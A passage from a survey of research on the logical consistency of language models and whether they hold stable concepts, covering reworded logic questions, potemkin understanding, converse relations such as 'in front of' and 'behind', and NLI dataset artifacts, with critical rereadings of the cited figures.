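Captions leave room for argument about the right label. The question families of Gu and Chen avoid most of this by using short logic problems with the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". One base question gives the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. They then reworked it in four ways:

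- The contrapositive version replaces the rule with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining".
- The double negation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.
- The negation flip asks whether the ground is not wet, so the correct answer changes to "no".
- The passive version asks whether the ground is "made wet". It serves as a control, because it changes the grammar and leaves the logic alone.

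Some families replace one of these with a rewritten quantifier ("all" or "some") or an application of De Morgan's laws. By De Morgan's laws, for example, "not (A or B)" is equivalent to "not A and not B".

| Model | Base question correct | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 85.4% |
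| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen describe the three middle columns as the share of families in which a model got both the base question and the reworked one right. That can't be quite correct, because GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scores 95.4% on double negation but got only 92.9% of the base questions right. The figures make sense if they are the share of families in which the two answers agree, even when both are wrong.

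The last column also counts consistently wrong answers as failures, but this hardly affects GPT-5.4-mini. In at least 38.6% of families, the model answered the base question correctly and then contradicted that answer, as the gap between its first and last columns shows.

Contradictions are common for contrapositives and double negations and rare for the passive. For GPT-5.4-mini, multiplying the success rates for each version, with some allowance for families that had no contrapositive, gives about 60%, which matches the family score Gu and Chen observed. The family score therefore reflects how hard the individual rewordings are, and there is no sign that a single misunderstanding affected whole families.

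Gu and Chen generated the questions from templates and checked them by hand, but did not measure whether independent judges agreed. They also used their labels loosely. The "contrapositive" version of "Are cats mammals?" was "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" This asks about a hypothetical claim and is not a contrapositive in the logical sense. The 72.4% may therefore combine several kinds of difficulty.

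### Extra reasoning and unwarranted doubt

Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason at length before answering raised its family score from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4's overall score stayed at 86.6%, but its results changed greatly for some types of family. It got every question right in 94% of the families with nested negations, up from 50%, and in 98% of those built on conditional fallacies, up from 84%. Its score on the quantifier families fell from 92% to 20%.

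Nearly all of the new errors were answers of "cannot be determined". GPT-5.4 gave this answer to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions without extra reasoning and to 119 with it, and Gu and Chen counted them all as wrong. The 119 included 24 of the 50 base questions, so the rewording was not the main problem. Excluding the quantifier families, the model's family score would have been 85.7% without extra reasoning and 97.7% with it.

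Gu and Chen see this as excessive caution about valid inferences with "all" and "some", but the model's answers to some questions may be defensible. In modern logic, "All unicorns have horns" does not entail "Some unicorn has a horn", because the first sentence counts as true if there are no unicorns. Traditional logic allows this inference. If any of the questions depended on it, longer reasoning might have led the model to apply a stricter standard than Gu and Chen intended.

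Merely instructing the models to think step by step had little effect. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's family score by 1.4 points and left GPT-5.4's unchanged.

Models can also show unwarranted doubt when they do too little reasoning. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 logical formulas from the FOLIO dataset and asked for an immediate answer of "true", "false" or "unknown". When the premises settled the answer, GPT-5.2 still answered "unknown" 41.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 72.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues warn that a looser prompt or written reasoning could change these figures, so they don't represent the best either model can do.

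A consistency test can miss this failure. If a hypothesis is true, its negation is false, and if one is unknown, so is the other. A model that answers "unknown" to both is therefore consistent, as is the model that labels every NLI pair neutral. The quantifier families reveal the problem only because Gu and Chen also required correct answers.

### What a score for a whole set adds to accuracy

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, the largest of these comparisons by number of models. It has 1,904 questions in 493 sets and covers six kinds of formal and everyday reasoning. A model is inconsistent if, for example, it affirms a conditional but denies its contrapositive. GPT-4.1 did best of the 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets.

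The sets contain 3.86 questions on average. A model that got each question right 83% of the time, with independent errors, would answer a whole set correctly with probability 0.83^3.86, or 48.7%, which is very close to the observed figure. This suggests that "consistent" here means something like "entirely correct", as it does for Gu and Chen. If so, the apparent gap between how well and how consistently GPT-4.1 reasons shows little more than that several questions are harder to get right than one.

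Among the other models, the gap between accuracy and set consistency ranged from 36 to 57 points. With sets of this size, independent errors can produce a gap of at most about 46 points, which happens when accuracy is near 62%. A wider gap means that the errors were spread over more sets than the same number of independent errors would be. That could happen if many sets contained one version, such as a contrapositive, that a model nearly always missed.

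A measure of consistency in the stricter sense must be able to count wrong answers as consistent with each other. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this by translating each answer into a logical commitment and checking whether all the commitments from one set of premises could be true together.

*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* measures how often a model affirms premises in separate conversations and then denies a conclusion that follows from them. Across 3,200 groups of questions, seven models did this between 17% and 58% of the time, depending on the length of the reasoning and its logical structure.

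These are real contradictions, but a baseline would help here as well. A model that denied 17% of true conclusions regardless of its answers about the premises would contradict its premises 17% of the time. To show that a model's answers are connected, one would have to find that it denies a conclusion less often when it has affirmed the premises than when it has rejected one of them.

### Which models the tests cover

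None of these studies tests GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, the newest model families of late 2026. The most recent models they test are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two studies closest to ordinary NLI used much older ones. Wu and Last tested no chat models, and the newest model Srikanth and Rudinger tested was GPT-4o.

Newer models may well do better on the same questions. *LogiConBench* (2026), a benchmark of logical consistency, reports that leading models already scored above 95% on earlier tests of this kind. Its hardest task gives a model a list of statements and asks for every way of labelling them true or false without contradiction. The best of 14 leading models got 34% of these exactly right. However, this task measures skill at solving a reasoning problem, so a model's score doesn't establish how often the model contradicts itself when answering related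 questions.

Most of these tests also keep the configuration fixed across questions, which may make the models look more consistent than they are. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, contradictions between related answers were roughly twice as common for four models when the configuration changed between questions.

### Word concepts or logical operators

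A contradiction in one of these tests could come from an unstable concept of a dog or a mammal, or from trouble with logical words such as "not", "if" and "all". For Gu and Chen's families of questions, the evidence mostly suggests trouble with the logical words. GPT-5.4 rarely failed a base question, so it could evidently answer whether cats are mammals. But without extra reasoning, it answered every question correctly in only half of the families with nested negations. One such question put the claim that cats are mammals inside three negated clauses, beginning "it is NOT the case that it is NOT true".

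Logical operators also have inferential roles. Part of the role of "not" is that a sentence and its double negation entail each other, so a model that accepts one and denies the other has departed from that role. GPT-5.4 made errors on nested negations, but it made none in the De Morgan families, which combine "not" with "and" and "or", and extra reasoning corrected most of the nested-negation errors. We would expect this pattern if the model had a stable concept of negation but had trouble applying it several times in a row, so the errors don't establish that it lacks the concept.

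Arkoudas and Batzoglou studied proofs whose formulas contain only letters and operators, so word meanings play no part. They scored how often a model's proofs fitted its own later verdicts on the individual steps. GPT-5.2 did best of nine models with 0.62 out of 1, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were lowest with 0.27. The score uses a logarithmic scale that magnifies small rates of conflict. Converting 0.62 back to a plain rate gives (6^0.38 − 1)/5, which means that about 20% of GPT-5.2's proofs conflicted with its own verdicts. The rate for the two lowest models was about 54%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou instead read 0.62 as a nearly 40% chance of conflict.

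They contrast these conflicts with the errors of a person who is wrong about a rule. Such a person will usually both use the mistaken rule in a proof and defend it when asked. Most of the models' errors did not belong to a stable, mistaken view of this kind.

There is less evidence about ordinary words. Lin and colleagues found contradictions in answers about family trees, but these could come from unstable use of words such as "mother" and "aunt" or from difficulty following several links. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* includes chains of categories, such as spaniel to dog to animal, but its range of 17% to 58% also covers pure propositional logic. Wu and Last's antonym examples are the closest to direct evidence. If a classifier treats "future" and "past" as incompatible in one pair but judges both to be entailed by the same premise, it has used "past" in two different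 ways. It is unknown how many of the violations they found are this clear, and their classifiers are far weaker than current models.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking the same plain, contrapositive and doubly negated questions about spaniels and dogs, robins and birds, and oaks and trees. Errors on the doubly negated questions for all three pairs would suggest that the model has trouble with double negation, while errors on every form of the spaniel question would suggest that it has trouble with the word "spaniel". Gu and Chen report their results by logical form and by type of reasoning problem, but not by the words the questions were about, so their figures can't show which explanation is right.

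## Tests centred on one concept

Someone who understands the word "haiku" can usually say what a haiku is, recognise one, write one and repair a faulty one. A researcher can therefore give a model several such tasks and check whether its answers are consistent with one another. Because every task uses the same concept, the results are more direct evidence of its stability than answers to a set of related logic questions. An error on one task is still ambiguous, because the model may have a different concept of a haiku in that task, or it may have the right concept and fail to apply it.

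### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) first ask why exams work for people. An exam covers a tiny share of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

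They express this idea formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every relevant string of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might actually hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which:

if *f* is in F and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in S, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the concept. A model might interpret the concept in a way no person would, and could then pass the keystone questions but go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

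Their benchmark uses definitions as the keystone and covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, nine ideas from game theory such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to classify examples, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit text so that the text became or stopped being an example.

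In a separate test that needed no human labels, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, including these seven, for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a new query, they then showed each item to the model that had written it and asked whether the item was an example of the concept.

The published scores for classification and for the test on a model's own examples are twice the error rate, so that guessing would score 1. Critics have objected that this makes the failures look worse than they are. The scale does help to compare a model with guessing, but a reader could easily take the overall classification score of 0.55 to mean that 55% of the answers were wrong, when the figure was 27.5%. The generation and editing scores are not doubled. This table gives plain error rates throughout:

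| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Conflicts with own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

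### How much of the gap concerns concepts

Even without the doubling, models define these concepts much better than they use them. Critics doubt that this gap is unique to models. Students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on their tasks, so the size of the human gap is unknown. The researchers reply that the tasks are not too hard for people, and give examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. But they picked those examples to illustrate the point, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

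Mancoridis and colleagues also address the objection that a correct definition alone is too weak a test of understanding. In a simulation, they also required a model to classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten more questions about the concept. The extra requirement helped only modestly. However, answering all ten correctly is a demanding standard, since a model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would do so only about 35% of the time.

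Some of the errors may come from the tasks. The researchers tested the classification of psychological biases on 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and took the majority view of three psychologists as the correct label. Each of the seven models got between 31% and 41% of its answers wrong. But when the models wrote their own examples of the same biases, experts rejected at most 27% of any model's examples, and none of Claude's. It may be hard to tell from a short post whether its author shows a bias such as "naive cynicism".

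In game theory the labels are exact, but the generation task added other demands. A model might have to produce a three-by-three payoff table with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. Gemini and Qwen failed all of these tasks. A model that understood Pareto optimality could still fail if it lost track of the numbers.

The formal framework cannot distinguish these cases from real misunderstanding, because it represents a person or model by a single function that either matches *f*\* everywhere or doesn't. So by this standard, a poet who miscounts a syllable once has the wrong interpretation of "haiku", just like someone who has never understood the word.

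Testing a model on its own examples avoids disputed labels, and the results differed widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's later judgement conflicted with the intended label for 52% of its game theory examples, about the rate expected by chance, and GPT-4o's did for 44%. Both models applied terms such as "weak dominance" differently when writing examples than when judging them. The two small reasoning models tested were much more consistent, with conflict rates of 8% for o1-mini and 1.5% for o3-mini.

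Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have incoherent concepts as well as mistaken ones. GPT-4o's results fit this conclusion, but DeepSeek-R1's do not, because its answers were almost always consistent with each other. R1's answers differed from the labels on 41% of the questions about psychological biases and only 9% of those about game theory, so much of its apparent misunderstanding is on questions whose labels are most open to dispute. A model can also do well on this test by choosing easy examples.

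In a harder version, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and then wrote a second answer to each with a subtle error. It graded the answers in separate queries. On average, 31% of the grades were wrong, and o3-mini's rate was 33%. Mancoridis and colleagues call their score a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because any conflict means the model was wrong either when answering or when grading. But a grader that approved everything would miss every deliberate error and get half the grades wrong. Gemini's 43% and Llama's 41% are not far from 50%, so leniency may explain much of their error rates.

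### Predicting an answer from related knowledge

Researchers can also keep the task the same and ask about other facts that involve the same concept. Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at this in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*. They asked whether a model that says mountains are tall knows what a mountain is, and whether we can predict its other answers about mountains.

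Sahu and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and found pairs of concepts in each question that were directly linked in ConceptNet, a database of common facts. They used a template to turn each link into a yes-or-no question, such as whether books are used for school. Some of the smaller models answered "yes" to almost everything, so they paired each true fact with a false one. They also tried several wordings and pairs of answer words, and took the answer the model gave the highest probability.

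A model's background score for a question is its average accuracy on the true and false facts. Sahu and colleagues used this score to predict whether the model would answer the main question correctly. They measured success by average precision, which is high when the questions with the best background scores are the ones the model gets right. Background facts involve the same concepts as the question but need not logically support the answer. For example, "Trees grow on mountains" counts as background for a question about whether peaks rise above the tree line.

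Across ten models with up to 66 billion parameters, background knowledge somewhat predicted whether a model answered the main questions correctly, and generally did so better for larger models. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because larger models were also more accurate on the main questions, which raises average precision by itself. If background scores were useless, average precision would roughly equal accuracy, so a model with 40% accuracy would score about 0.4 and one with 60% about 0.6. To show that a model's knowledge is coherent, one would have to subtract this baseline.

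*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) applies to mathematics the stricter idea that a model that can answer a question should also be able to answer questions about the concepts that question depends on. For each correct answer, the paper measures the share of prerequisite questions the model also got right, which should be close to 1. Here too, a very accurate model will score well whether or not its answers depend on each other. It would be more informative to compare this share with the share for questions the model got wrong.

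### Plausible events at different levels of generality

Plausibility judgements can also test relations like the one between "dog" and "animal", without any mention of entailment. If it is plausible that a person breathes, it should be plausible that a dentist does. Porada's thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025), reports that a model trained to judge plausibility could accept the first and reject the second. Porada and others first published these experiments, which used RoBERTa, in 2021.

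Porada trained the model to distinguish events described in Wikipedia from random variations on them. The model then scored test events at every level of WordNet's hierarchy of categories. Plausibility doesn't pass up or down a hierarchy as strictly as entailment does. For example, a baby fits inside a shoebox, but a person generally doesn't. Porada therefore assumes only that plausibility should rise to a peak at the most fitting level and then fall. For example, "a bird flies" is more plausible than either "a penguin flies" or "an animal flies".

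One of Porada's measures counts how often a score is higher or lower than both of its neighbours in the hierarchy. A sequence with a single peak has at most one such score, but about half of RoBERTa's scores met this condition. Random scores would meet it two-thirds of the time, so the hierarchy had little influence on the model's judgements.

Giving the model the names of the higher categories as extra input did not help. Porada then forced consistency by taking the highest score an event received at any level. This raised agreement with human judgements from 0.66 to 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The gain suggests that some of the inconsistencies were errors rather than reasonable departures from the single-peak assumption.

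Newer models may do better. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that language models' internal representations reflect human judgements of how plausible an event is. However, agreement with people on single events does not guarantee consistent judgements about "person" and "dentist". Porada's model showed some agreement with people but little of this consistency.

### "In front of" and "behind"

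The inferential role of "in front of" includes the rule that if Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is behind Amy. Jiang and Zhai, whose measures of agreement came up earlier, built their main test on this rule. They describe a line of people by comparing each neighbouring pair, shuffle the sentences, and ask the model whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. In the original version, every sentence uses "in front of". The reworded version describes the same line but reorders the sentences and rewrites some of them with "behind", so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy".

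The lines had between four and 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of prompts at each length. The models answered only "yes" or "no", and GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting. The table shows accuracy on each version and how often the two answers agreed.

| People in line | GPT-4.1, original | GPT-4.1, reworded | GPT-4.1, agreement | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, reworded | GPT-5, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
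| 4 | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| 16 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| 128 | 94.0% | 92.5% | 87.9% | 97.5% | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| 256 | 89.5% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 92.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| 1,024 | 77.5% | 68.5% | 67.3% | 76.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |

With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. The people at the two ends each appear in one sentence, and either sentence is enough to give the answer. If Amy's only sentence puts her in front of Bob, she must be first. So the task could mainly require finding a single sentence among 1,023, not making a long chain of inferences. Jiang and Zhai say their results can't separate failures of inference from failures of retrieval.

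In the control conditions, across all lengths, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time when given an identical prompt twice, and 92.6% when only the order of the sentences changed. When every sentence used "behind" as well, agreement fell to 79.7%. GPT-5's figures were 93.7%, 91.1% and 81.2%. The number of sentences to search was the same in each condition, so the choice of word had its own effect on agreement.

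A model might do well on the original version by matching words. "Is Amy in front of Dan?" shares a phrase with "Amy is in front of Bob", and a model that looked for this phrase would answer correctly without using the link to "behind". The reworded version removes that clue. GPT-4.1 can't be relying only on matching, since its scores on short reworded lines are nearly perfect, but it may rely on matching more as lines get longer.

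### The same order in other words

When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", the ranking of the models changed. These figures cover all lengths:

| Model | Front/behind, original | Front/behind, agreement | Left/right, original | Left/right, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 87.9% | 70.9% | 77.7% |
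| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.1% | 86.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 72.5% | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 67.1% | 70.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 57.3% | 64.2% | 66.9% |

GPT-4.1 fell from second place to fourth, and Qwen3.5-27B rose from third to first. The underlying lines were identical, so a general limit on handling long lists doesn't explain the change. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original left/right prompts, although "yes" was correct for only half. It did better on the reworded version, with 83.8% accuracy. A habit of saying "yes" that depends on the vocabulary is a more likely explanation for this pattern than confusion about left and right.

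Jiang and Zhai also tested the Qwen models with a wider range of vocabularies, including invented ones. With "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than", Qwen3.5-27B was right 87.1% of the time and its answers agreed in 87.6% of pairs. With "vorpward of" and "morpward of", its accuracy on reworded prompts was close to guessing, even though the prompt stated that the two words were converses. Every model they tested on these two words showed almost no agreement beyond chance.

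The difference may be that "zorbic" appears in a familiar construction. A model that already treats "more … than" and "less … than" as converses doesn't need to know anything about "zorbic". For "vorpward", it has to work out the link from the stated rule and then use it, which these models couldn't do when they had to answer at once. Jiang and Zhai don't rule out that a model could learn an unfamiliar word's role in some other way.

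Their training experiments also suggest that such links can be tied to particular words. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on correct answers for six other pairs of relations, including left/right, until it scored 100% on them, but its agreement on front/behind stayed at about 57%. When they instead rewarded the model for correct answers it had produced itself, the training carried over better. Agreement on front/behind rose to 73.3%, though it was still no better than chance for lines of 256 or more people.

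### What extra reasoning repairs

Jiang and Zhai gave the front/behind test to GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. At the two highest levels, almost all of its errors disappeared for lines of up to 1,024 people.

| Effort | Up to 1,024: original | Reworded | Agreement | 2,048: original | Reworded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
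| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

The shorter lines were a little easier here than in the main experiment. All the sentences with "behind" described people towards one end of the line, whereas with 2,048 people they were scattered at random. Length alone therefore can't explain the drop in the reworded scores. But at high effort, with the same 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 got 94.0% of the original prompts right and only 65.0% of the reworded ones, so extra reasoning did not eliminate the difference between the two wordings.

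Qwen3.5-27B had a different limitation. When allowed to reason for up to 24,000 tokens, it ran out on many questions, but the answers it completed were almost all correct. Its two answers agreed in 99.9% of the pairs where it completed both. Counting every unfinished pair as a disagreement lowers this figure to 75.4%. The lower figure is the right one for deciding whether to rely on the system, but it is weak evidence about what "behind" means to the model.

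### Lacking a concept and failing to apply it

A model that has learned a concept can still fail to retrieve a stored fact, overlook the relevant sentence in the prompt, or reach the right conclusion and then give a different answer.

The "reversal curse", which *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses alongside potemkin understanding, is a failure to retrieve a stored fact. Models often can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent's name. This is poor evidence that they lack the concept of a parent, since the fact may be stored in a form that lets them answer only one of the questions. A researcher can test this by putting the fact in the prompt. Jiang and Zhai's prompts contain every fact the model needs, so their results can't be due to gaps in stored knowledge, although the model still has to find the right sentence.

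*STEMVerse* (2026) describes a Qwen model that failed at the last step. In its reasoning, the model correctly stated that general relativity is not a gauge theory and that the theories of the other three forces are, but it then chose an answer that contradicted this. *CORE* (2025) reports similar cases in mathematics, where GPT-4o could describe the concept behind an exercise it had just got wrong. The Qwen case is stronger evidence that the model had the concept, because Qwen had applied the idea to the problem, while GPT-4o may only have recited a textbook definition.

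A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, can show whether the model has information that its answers don't reflect. On lines of up to 32 people, Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to 96% of the original front/behind prompts, yet a probe trained by Jiang and Zhai could tell almost perfectly which prompts should be answered "yes". The model had the information, but its preference for "yes" seems to have overridden it. For the reworded prompts with "vorpward" and "morpward", the probe did hardly better than one trained on shuffled labels, so it is much more plausible that the model had never formed the link for these words.

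If a model fails at first but does well once it has more time or a hint that contains no new information about the concept, it probably had the concept already. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses this reasoning for questions about what people believe. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time, but got only 27.5% of the questions right when it had to apply that knowledge to the character's behaviour. Various interventions closed part of this gap, which suggests that it was partly a failure to apply knowledge the model had.

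On some theories of concepts, recovery isn't conclusive evidence that a model has the concept. A model that reasons at length could translate each "behind" into "in front of" by following an explicit rule. Peacocke's view requires the inferences to be compelling without further argument, so success that depends on a long derivation would be weaker evidence. This objection applies less to GPT-4.1, which used no extended reasoning and still treated the two words as converses almost without fail in lines of up to 16 people.

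### A role that holds only for short inputs

Jiang and Zhai borrow Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They count a model as competent only if it answers correctly in every wording and at every length, which GPT-4.1 does not. This failure may not mean that GPT-4.1 has only part of the concept "behind". Most people would probably fail too if they had to answer at once about a shuffled line of 1,024 names, though Jiang and Zhai tested no people. We wouldn't conclude that those people only partly understand "behind", just as we don't think a child has half the concept of addition because she makes mistakes with twenty-digit numbers.

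"Partial possession" fits better when a model fails to make some of the inferences however easy the question is, which is what Piantadosi and Hill mean by having part of a concept. An example would be a model that used "in front of" correctly but could never infer "behind" from it. GPT-4.1 makes that inference in short lines but less reliably as the lines get longer, which looks more like a limit on applying the concept.

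GPT-4.1's results with "left" and "right" are harder to classify. The reworded version did better than the original at every length from eight people upwards, so the problem begins well before the lines are long. If the habit of saying "yes" explains the whole problem, the role of the words could still be intact in the model's activations, as the probe suggests for "in front of" in Qwen3.5-9B. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine GPT-4.1's activations, so that explanation remains a guess.

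*Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, says that language models appear to have "some understanding" of language, and *Agentic Large Language Models* calls their understanding in use real but uneven. These descriptions are fair but don't help predict a model's next answer, so it is more useful to state the conditions under which a role holds. For GPT-4.1, "in front of" and "behind" work as converses at least 98% of the time in lines of four to 16 people, but much less dependably in lines of several hundred.

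## Surface cues and remembered facts

A model can correctly label "Rex is a spaniel" as entailing "Rex is a dog" without using the meaning of "spaniel" or "dog". The two sentences share three of their four words, "dog" is a much more common word than "spaniel", and if Rex were famous, the model might remember reading that he is a dog. All three cues happen to give the right label here. Because such cues can make a model's answers look more or less consistent than its concepts are, researchers have built controls that remove one cue at a time.

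### Telltale words in the hypothesis

The workers who wrote hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI saved effort by falling into habits that left patterns in the data. Gururangan and colleagues pointed this out in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), as *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) recounts. For example, a quick way to write a false caption is to deny part of the original, which makes "not" a sign of contradiction. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", a classifier that has learned this sign will correctly label "The dogs are not moving" a contradiction. It will also label "The dogs are not indoors" a contradiction, although the premise entails it.

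The simplest control is to hide the premise. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. It chose the right label for 69.0% of SNLI's test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored about 55%, compared with 35%. It beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets and matched it on the other four, so how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label varies by dataset.

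The cues remain when a language model replaces the workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 72% of SNLI items and 88% of the items GPT-4 wrote. This makes it more likely that telltale words helped Blanck and colleagues' classifier with the contradictions language models wrote.

There is much less evidence about large models that answer from a prompt. *SEA-NLI* (2026) tested two models with 27 billion parameters on a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. They scored 77% to 88% with the premise and 21% to 29% without it. Random guessing would score 33%, so the paper concludes that its hypotheses contain no simple cues to the answer.

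But these are F1 scores, which penalise a model for neglecting a label. If the paper averages F1 over three equally common labels, a model that always answered "neutral" would score about 17%. The two models may have mostly answered "neutral", which is sensible when there is no premise. They also weren't trained on this dataset, so they couldn't learn its writers' habits from it. A word like "not" could therefore still sway their answers when they are given both sentences. One could test this by keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise so that the correct label changes.

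This cue inflates scores on the transitivity rules, which a hypothesis-only classifier can never break, and lowers them on the symmetry of contradiction.

### Word overlap

When two sentences share many words, one often entails the other, so a classifier can learn to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. McCoy and colleagues built HANS in 2019 to detect this. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) describes one type of HANS item, which swaps subject and object. "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor" contain the same words, but neither entails the other.

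HANS also has items in which the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, such as the premise "The dog near the cat barked" with the hypothesis "The cat barked". In others, the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. For instance, "If the dog barked, the cat ran" doesn't entail "The dog barked".

In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT classifiers with ordinary training recognised over 97% of the true entailments in HANS. They rejected only 9.5% of the false ones in which the hypothesis reused words from the premise, 1.4% of those in which it was an unbroken run of words from the premise, and 5.3% of those in which it was a clause of the premise. Among the paper's corrective methods that preserved accuracy on true entailments, the most successful raised these figures to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%.

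BERT dates from 2018, and newer models are clearly better at simple cases of this kind. "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is in front of Amy" also share all their words, so a model that relied on overlap would have to guess. GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time on Jiang and Zhai's problems about lines of four people.

The effect on consistency depends on the items. Suppose a classifier answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. It satisfies reflexivity, because a sentence contains all its own words. It also satisfies transitivity, because if P contains all of H's words and H contains all of Z's, then P contains all of Z's. This classifier would be consistent but still give the wrong answer in the example about the doctor and the president.

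A classifier that relies on word overlap would make mistakes on negation. Given the premise "The dog is not asleep" and the hypothesis "The dog is asleep", it would predict entailment because the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. If it had also learned that "not" in a hypothesis signals contradiction, it would label the reversed pair a contradiction, violating the rule that contradiction is symmetric. Overlap may also explain some of the violations that Wu and Last found when they swapped a single word for its opposite.

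### Remembering that the hypothesis is true

Attestation bias is a model's tendency to judge a hypothesis entailed because it has learned the hypothesis as a fact, whether or not the premise supports it (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*). The bias comes from the text a model learns from, so it can affect models that were never trained on an NLI dataset.

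In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of "Geysers are common to New Zealand" and "Geysers are found in New Zealand". The first sentence entails the second, but a model could give the right answer just by knowing where geysers are. To separate recall from inference, they replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician from Texas". After this change, the premise no longer entails the hypothesis.

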